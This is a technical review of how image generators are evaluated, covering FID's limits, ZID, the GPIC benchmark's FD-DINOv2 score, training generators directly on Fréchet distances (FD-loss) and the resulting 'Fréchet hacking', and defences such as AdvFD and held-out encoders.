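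The Fréchet distance cannot distinguish these two problems because it squares the difference in standard deviation. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the photographs, a standard deviation of either 0.75 or 1.25 in the generated images adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to the distance. Lee and Kim could tell the two problems apart only by comparing the variances directly.

In *What FID Hides* (August 2026), Chen offers another way to separate them. The method, ZID, compares how similar the generated images are to one another with how similar the real ones are. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times to see how large a difference could arise by chance. A negative result means the generated images have too little variety, and a positive result means they are too spread out.

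Chen tested this on DiT with different strengths of guidance. For one ImageNet category, FID was 121.0 at a guidance of 1 and 121.3 at a guidance of 8, which would suggest that the two settings are equally good. ZID was +44.7 at the first setting and −128.3 at the second. Precision rose from 0.41 to 0.77 and recall fell from 0.73 to 0.11, so stronger guidance made the images more realistic but much less varied. ZID changed from positive to negative in all six categories tested.

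ZID combines three measures of similarity and reports a conflict instead of a direction if they disagree, as they did for a small diffusion model at 15 and 25 steps. Chen also altered the features that DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, extracted from real images, and ZID detected both reduced and excessive spread. The paper uses DINOv2 only as an additional encoder for the small diffusion model, without separate results, and Chen did not test CLIP. The paper has no human ratings, so it does not show how much lost or excess variety people would notice.

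## Generators trained on the features that score them

When researchers compete on a score, they have an incentive to train their generators to do well on it. Projected GAN was an accidental case, because its discriminators used an ImageNet classifier similar to the one behind FID. Early attempts to train generators directly on the Fréchet distance estimated it from small batches of images. In 2026, researchers made such training practical at large scale with a method that works with any encoder. Generators can therefore also be trained to do well on FID's replacements, such as FD-DINOv2, which a new benchmark uses as its main score.

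### The GPIC benchmark

The benchmark comes with *GPIC*, an image collection from May 2026. It has 100 million captioned training images, 200,000 validation images and 1 million test images, mostly from Flickr. To score a model, researchers generate 50,000 images from a fixed set of test captions and calculate the FD-DINOv2 between these images and all 1 million test images. Researchers usually compute ImageNet scores against the training photographs, so a generator that copies them scores well. GPIC's reference images are not in the training set, so copying training images doesn't give a generator the same advantage.

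Even a set of 50,000 real test images has an FD-DINOv2 of 7.44 when compared with the full test set. The difference in means contributes only 0.04 of this. The rest comes from the covariances, which 50,000 images are too few to estimate exactly.

GPIC also trained a simple text-to-image model, JiT-T2I, for one pass through the training images. Its best score was 76.25, about ten times that of the real images, at a guidance strength of 6.25, the highest of three tried. A strength of 1.75 gave 204.01. Stronger guidance had raised FID for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO captions, so the best setting depends on the model, the encoder and the reference set. JiT-T2I's precision was 0.942, almost the same as the 0.949 for real images, which fits the earlier evidence that visible flaws barely affect precision in DINOv2's feature space.

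GPIC bases its case for DINOv2 largely on ImageNet. Several generators have a lower FID than 50,000 real validation photographs, so FID can no longer measure how far these generators are from real images. All the generators tested with DINOv2 still have a higher FD-DINOv2 than the photographs do. The score therefore has room to fall, but this does not show that a lower score means better pictures. For evidence of that, GPIC relies on the human study by Stein and colleagues.

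GPIC strongly discourages using DINOv2 features, or any loss related to FD-DINOv2, in models submitted to its benchmark, and requires anyone who does so to disclose it. One reason is that such training teaches a generator to match the feature space that will be used to score it. Another is that DINOv2 may have been trained on some of GPIC's test images.

### Eight versions of DINOv2

FD-DINOv2 also depends on which of the network's four sizes is used and whether it has registers, which are extra tokens that reduce abnormally large values in the feature maps. In the small, base and large sizes, the versions with registers consistently gave lower distances. Their features cover a much narrower range of values, and the Fréchet distance decreases as the scale of the features decreases. Registers made little difference in the fourth and largest size.

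*GPIC* reports strong agreement among the eight versions about the order of five ImageNet generators, with a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of 0.795, where 1 means identical rankings. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of versions. With five generators, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.9, and swapping two separate pairs lowers it to 0.8, so two versions can easily disagree about closely matched generators. The paper also gives an average Pearson correlation of 0.847, but that includes the real validation photographs, whose low distance probably raises the correlation.

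The benchmark uses the large version without registers, which Stein and colleagues recommended for final results. A researcher who switches to a version with registers could report a much lower distance for the same images.

### Turning the distance into a training objective

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, from April 2026, presents FD-loss, a method for training a generator to lower the Fréchet distance. Every term in the distance is differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change to the generator would affect it. But a reliable distance needs about 50,000 images, and calculating gradients through all of them at every training step would take too much computing. A normal training batch is too small to estimate the covariances. Training with single batches of 1,024 images worsened the generator's FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

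FD-loss estimates the distance from many batches but calculates gradients only through the newest one. It keeps a running mean μ of the generated feature vectors and a running second moment M, which is the average of each vector multiplied by its own transpose. Each new batch updates them:

μ_new = β μ_old + (1 − β) μ_batch

M_new = β M_old + (1 − β) M_batch

The covariance is then M_new − μ_new μ_newᵀ. The constant β sets how slowly old batches lose influence, and the main experiments use 0.999. The method compares this mean and covariance with those of the real images, which the researchers calculate once in advance. The generator receives no real images during this training.

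Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.30 over the real images and a running mean of 0.50 over the generated ones. A new batch with a mean of 0.40 moves the running mean only to 0.4999. Because the running mean is still too high, the gradient pushes the feature down in the current images. Over thousands of batches, these corrections bring the two means together, and the covariances converge in the same way.

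The researchers also tried a queue that stores the features of recent images. With 50,000 images in the queue, FID fell to 0.89, close to the 0.81 from the running averages. With 500,000, FID was 1.22, still better than the original 3.31, but the distances with other encoders got worse on average. The researchers attribute this to outdated features. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the features in the running averages are even older, at about 1,000 steps on average, compared with about 240 in the long queue.

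### What happened in the other feature spaces

The researchers' combined score, FDr⁶, takes the ratio between the distances of generated images and real validation photographs, for which 1 means equally close to the training set, and averages it over six encoders:

FDr⁶ = (1/6) Σ_i FD_i(generated, training) / FD_i(validation, training)

The encoders are Inception-V3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2, which learns from captions as CLIP does.

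The main comparison starts from pMF-B, a small generator that produces an ImageNet picture in one step. The researchers trained copies of it further with different encoders, then scored every copy with all six encoders. Each row of the table shows one copy, and the columns give the ratios.

| Encoder used in training | Inception-V3 | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
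| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
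| SigLIP2, Inception-V3 and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on a single encoder improved scores most in that encoder's own feature space. Training on Inception-V3 cut FID from 3.31 to 0.81, about half the validation photographs' 1.68, but lowered the CLIP ratio by only 10 per cent. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 made FID worse but improved FDr⁶ more than training on Inception-V3 did. The researchers judged that all the trained copies looked better than the original. The copy with the lowest FID did not look best, and those trained with newer encoders produced objects with better structure.

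Training the small generator on DINOv2 features reduced its FD-DINOv2 from 143.70 to 29.93. RAE-XL, which has seven times as many parameters and takes up to 50 steps per image, scores practically the same, at 29.92. But RAE-XL's images are closer to the real photographs when measured with any of the other five encoders, and its FDr⁶ is 3.26, against 8.47 for the small generator. No raters compared the two.

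FID and the other distances also moved in opposite directions when the researchers used FD-loss to turn JiT-H, a diffusion-type model that normally takes 50 steps, into a one-step generator. With Inception-V3 as the only encoder, its FID fell from 1.97 to 0.72, while its FDr⁶ rose from 7.66 to 10.18. The new FID is lower than the 0.85 that Vashist and colleagues measured for 50,000 of ImageNet's own training photographs.

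In a stress test, the researchers trained pMF-B to improve its Inception-V3 scores as much as possible, using 100 times the normal learning rate. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and FDr⁶ rose to 50.66. This is the clearest case of a good FID with visibly damaged images, although the high learning rate makes it an extreme one.

### How far the best generators are from photographs

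Training on several encoders at once avoids some of these conflicts. FD-loss divides each encoder's distance by its current value, so that encoders with larger distances don't dominate. Trained with SigLIP2, Inception-V3 and MAE together, pMF-H, the largest version of the one-step generator, reached an FDr⁶ of 1.89 at 256 × 256 pixels and 1.81 at 512 × 512. The best existing generator in the comparison, REPA-E, had 3.04.

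The 1.89 is an average of six very different ratios: 0.46 with Inception-V3, 0.57 with ConvNeXt, 0.35 with MAE, 1.74 with DINOv2, 2.46 with SigLIP2 and 5.77 with CLIP. CLIP alone contributes half of the total. A ratio below 1 means that the generated images are statistically closer to the training set than real photographs are. This is no sign of extra realism, but the three ratios below 1 still offset the higher ones. If each of them counted as 1, the average would be 2.16.

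The paper interprets a ratio of 2 as meaning that generated images are "perceptually twice as far" from the training set as real ones, but the calculation doesn't support that. The Fréchet distance is a squared distance between feature statistics, and nobody has shown that doubling it doubles the difference people see.

In the human study, 17 people cast 2,929 votes on pairs of 3 × 3 grids of images from the same ImageNet category, choosing the grid with higher visual fidelity or a tie. For all three families of generator, they preferred the version trained with FD-loss to the original. In a separate comparison with real photographs, pMF-H after this training did best of three generators, but people still preferred the photographs. FID rated pMF-H much better than the photographs, at 0.77 against 1.68, while FDr⁶ ranked the photographs ahead, as the voters did.

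The votes are weaker evidence for choosing between encoders. The trained models in the study all used the same three encoders, and training improved both their FID and their FDr⁶. A preference for them over the originals is therefore consistent with either score. The copies of pMF-B trained on single encoders would have been a better test, because they share a starting point but differ sharply in which distance they minimise. The claim that the copy with the lowest FID did not look best is based on the researchers' own inspection.

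### Fréchet hacking

Gao, Zhou and colleagues named this problem Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD* (August 2026). They use the term for cases where the distance used for training keeps falling while the images, or their distances in other feature spaces, stop improving or get worse.

They first showed this with a fixed generator, pMF-B, by learning a single noise pattern to add to all of its images, optimized only to lower FID. The noise was clearly visible, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. They then followed JiT-B, a small version of JiT, as it trained on Inception-V3 features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its distance ratio with Inception-V3 fell by 29.4 per cent, while its ratio with CLIP rose by 8.5 per cent.

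Training with three encoders does not remove the imbalance. The table compares the average ratio over those encoders (SigLIP2, Inception-V3 and MAE) with the average over three held-out encoders (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). The averages for the training encoders are calculated from the published averages over all six encoders and over the held-out three.

| Generator | Method | FID | Training encoders | Held-out encoders |
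|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | Original, 50 steps | 1.97 | 6.25 | 9.07 |
| JiT-H | FD-loss | 0.75 | 0.85 | 4.44 |
| JiT-H | AdvFD | 0.72 | 0.67 | 2.93 |
| pMF-H | Original | 2.29 | 7.65 | 6.09 |
| pMF-H | FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| pMF-H | AdvFD | 0.74 | 0.98 | 2.50 |

FD-loss lowered the average for the training encoders by 86 per cent on both generators, and the average for the held-out encoders by 51 per cent on JiT-H and 56 per cent on pMF-H. The held-out fall suggests real improvement, and the human votes support this for these models. But anyone who looked only at the training encoders would greatly overestimate it.

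Gao and colleagues argue that the cause is the fixed encoder, because the generator gets no training signal to correct flaws that the encoder does not detect. Their remedy, AdvFD, adds a copy of Inception-V3 that keeps learning. Training alternates between the generator and this copy. The generator is updated to reduce the distance between real and generated images, as measured by three fixed encoders and the learning one. The learning encoder is then updated to increase that distance in its own features, which exposes remaining differences. AdvFD resembles a GAN, except that the second network changes how images are compared instead of judging each image.

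Such an encoder could cheat by multiplying all its features by a constant, which enlarges the distance without revealing anything new about the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features ψ(x) of each image x:

ψ̄(x) = (ψ(x) − μ)(Σ + εI)^(−1/2)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With a single feature, whitening amounts to subtracting the real mean and dividing by the real standard deviation. Doubling the feature also doubles its standard deviation, so the change cancels. Training JiT-B this way gave an FID of 0.79 with whitening and 10.69 without it.

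AdvFD lowered JiT-H's held-out average by a further 34 per cent compared with FD-loss, but lowered pMF-H's by only 7 per cent. JiT-H's held-out average was still more than four times its average for the training encoders. Gao and colleagues describe the images as cleaner and more coherent, but report no human study.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a fourth, fixed encoder would work as well as one that keeps changing. With the extra Inception-V3 copy frozen, JiT-B had an FID of 1.62 and an FDr⁶ of 11.02, compared with 1.00 and 5.53 for ordinary FD-loss. Training with ordinary FD-loss for longer, to match AdvFD's computing time, gave an FID of 1.71 and an FDr⁶ of 7.70. They conclude that the encoder has to keep changing. The controls don't clearly support this, because most of the deterioration was in the encoders used for training. The average for those encoders rose from 2.61 to 13.33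 with the frozen copy and to 6.77 with longer training, while the held-out average barely changed from 8.45. Fréchet hacking should produce the opposite pattern, so these runs probably failed for another reason, such as unstable training.

### Generators built on DINOv2 features

A generator can benefit from DINOv2 features without training on FD-DINOv2. REPA trains the generator to make its internal features resemble DINOv2's. A generator that uses a representation autoencoder produces encoder features instead of pixels, and a second network turns them into an image. RAE-XL does this with DINOv2 features. In both cases, if DINOv2 features don't capture a flaw, training may not correct it and FD-DINOv2 may not reflect it.

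The results in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* suggest that this is a much milder problem than training on the distance. They include SiT-XL/2, a diffusion-type generator, with and without REPA. With REPA, the distance was 46 per cent lower in DINOv2's feature space and 28 to 40 per cent lower in the other five feature spaces. Direct training on DINOv2 features, by contrast, had cut FD-DINOv2 by 79 per cent but made FID worse. The two SiT models also used guidance differently, so REPA may not explain the whole improvement.

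RAE-XL has the lowest FD-DINOv2 of the generators that did not use FD-loss. Its images are closer to real photographs than BAR-L's when measured with DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2, but further away with Inception-V3, ConvNeXt or CLIP. RAE-XL's use of DINOv2 features may have helped its FD-DINOv2, but this cannot be the only reason for its lead over BAR-L, because it also leads with MAE and SigLIP2, which were trained differently from DINOv2.

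*GPIC* reports that on ImageNet, even models trained with DINOv2 features have a higher FD-DINOv2 than real validation photographs. In the FD-loss comparison, RAE-XL has a value of 29.92, while the validation photographs have 14.19. Training with DINOv2 features has therefore not made FD-DINOv2 useless for comparing these models with real images, as FID has become for the best generators.

But these models were not trained to minimise FD-DINOv2. The only generator in the paper trained directly on DINOv2 features was a version of the small pMF-B, and its ratio was still 2.11. A larger generator might well get below 1, since pMF-H's ratio with MAE fell from 6.25 to 0.35 after FD-loss training that included MAE.

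*Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (Seri, Malnick and Avidan, November 2026) provides a text-to-image example. Its method finds images with captions similar to the prompt, averages their features, and shifts the generator's starting noise slightly towards that average. In tests on three generators and three image collections, it had the lowest FD-DINOv2 in all nine combinations and the lowest CMMD in eight.

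The exception was SeFi-Image with COCO captions. SeFi-Image is built partly on DINOv2 features, and the new method improved its FD-DINOv2 from 475.1 to 470.6 but worsened its CMMD from 0.559 to 0.602. Seri and colleagues treat CMMD as the more independent score for this generator because the method also calculates its average in a space made from DINOv2 features.

Their reasoning is sound, but it does not settle which score was right. FD-DINOv2 improved by only 1 per cent, while FID, which does not use DINOv2 either, improved by 15 per cent, from 37.32 to 31.60. The third score got worse, and nobody asked people to compare the images. The same caution should apply to CMMD when the generator uses an encoder like CMMD's. Scale-RAE, another of the three generators, works with SigLIP2 features, which come from training on captions much as CLIP's do, so FD-DINOv2 is probably the more independent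 score for it.

### How independent is a held-out encoder?

The obvious precaution is to leave the training encoders out of the evaluation. Park, Kim and colleagues did this for a new one-step generator in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (October 2026). They left FD-loss's FID of 0.72 out of their comparison because FD-loss's developers had optimised that distance directly. They also reported an average ratio over five encoders, without ConvNeXt, which they had used in training.

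Across the 11 models in the ImageNet comparison, the rank correlation between FID and the five-encoder average is about 0.03, so the two rankings are practically unrelated. The largest new model came first on both, but a smaller new model with an FID of 1.47 had an average ratio of 12.71, while pMF-H had a worse FID (2.15) and a better average (8.14).

Park and colleagues state that they used none of the five scoring encoders in training. This is true of the exact networks, but one of their training encoders was a convolutional network trained as a masked autoencoder, and one of the scoring encoders, MAE, is a vision transformer trained by the same method. An average over the five scoring encoders could hide an advantage on one of them.

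The experiments with pMF-B suggest that a held-out encoder is a weaker check if it learned from similar images, or by a similar method, to the encoder used in training. Training on SigLIP2 lowered the CLIP ratio by 53 per cent, more than training on any other single encoder. Training on ConvNeXt halved the Inception-V3 ratio, while training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 raised it. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* lists ConvNeXt as self-supervised, but the version it uses was fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, which Inception-V3 was also trained on. The results could also mean that training on SigLIP2 improved the pictures more, and only human ratings could separate the two explanations.

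A combined score has a related weakness. Four of the six encoders in FDr⁶ (Inception-V3, ConvNeXt, MAE and DINOv2) have learned from ImageNet photographs, and the other two learn from captions, so the six are not independent. Researchers can also train on the combined score once it becomes a standard. The generator with the best FDr⁶ so far was trained on three of the six encoders. The researchers who proposed the score used human voters partly to check that they had not found "a broader but still hackable automatic metric".

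Using more encoders makes hacking harder. There is no reason to expect a noise pattern that lowers FID to also lower the distances with five other encoders, and when a stress test produced damaged images at an FID of 2.09, the damage was obvious from their FDr⁶. But a held-out encoder can detect only flaws that affect its features, and the FD-loss researchers believe that generated images still have flaws that none of the encoders they tested captures.
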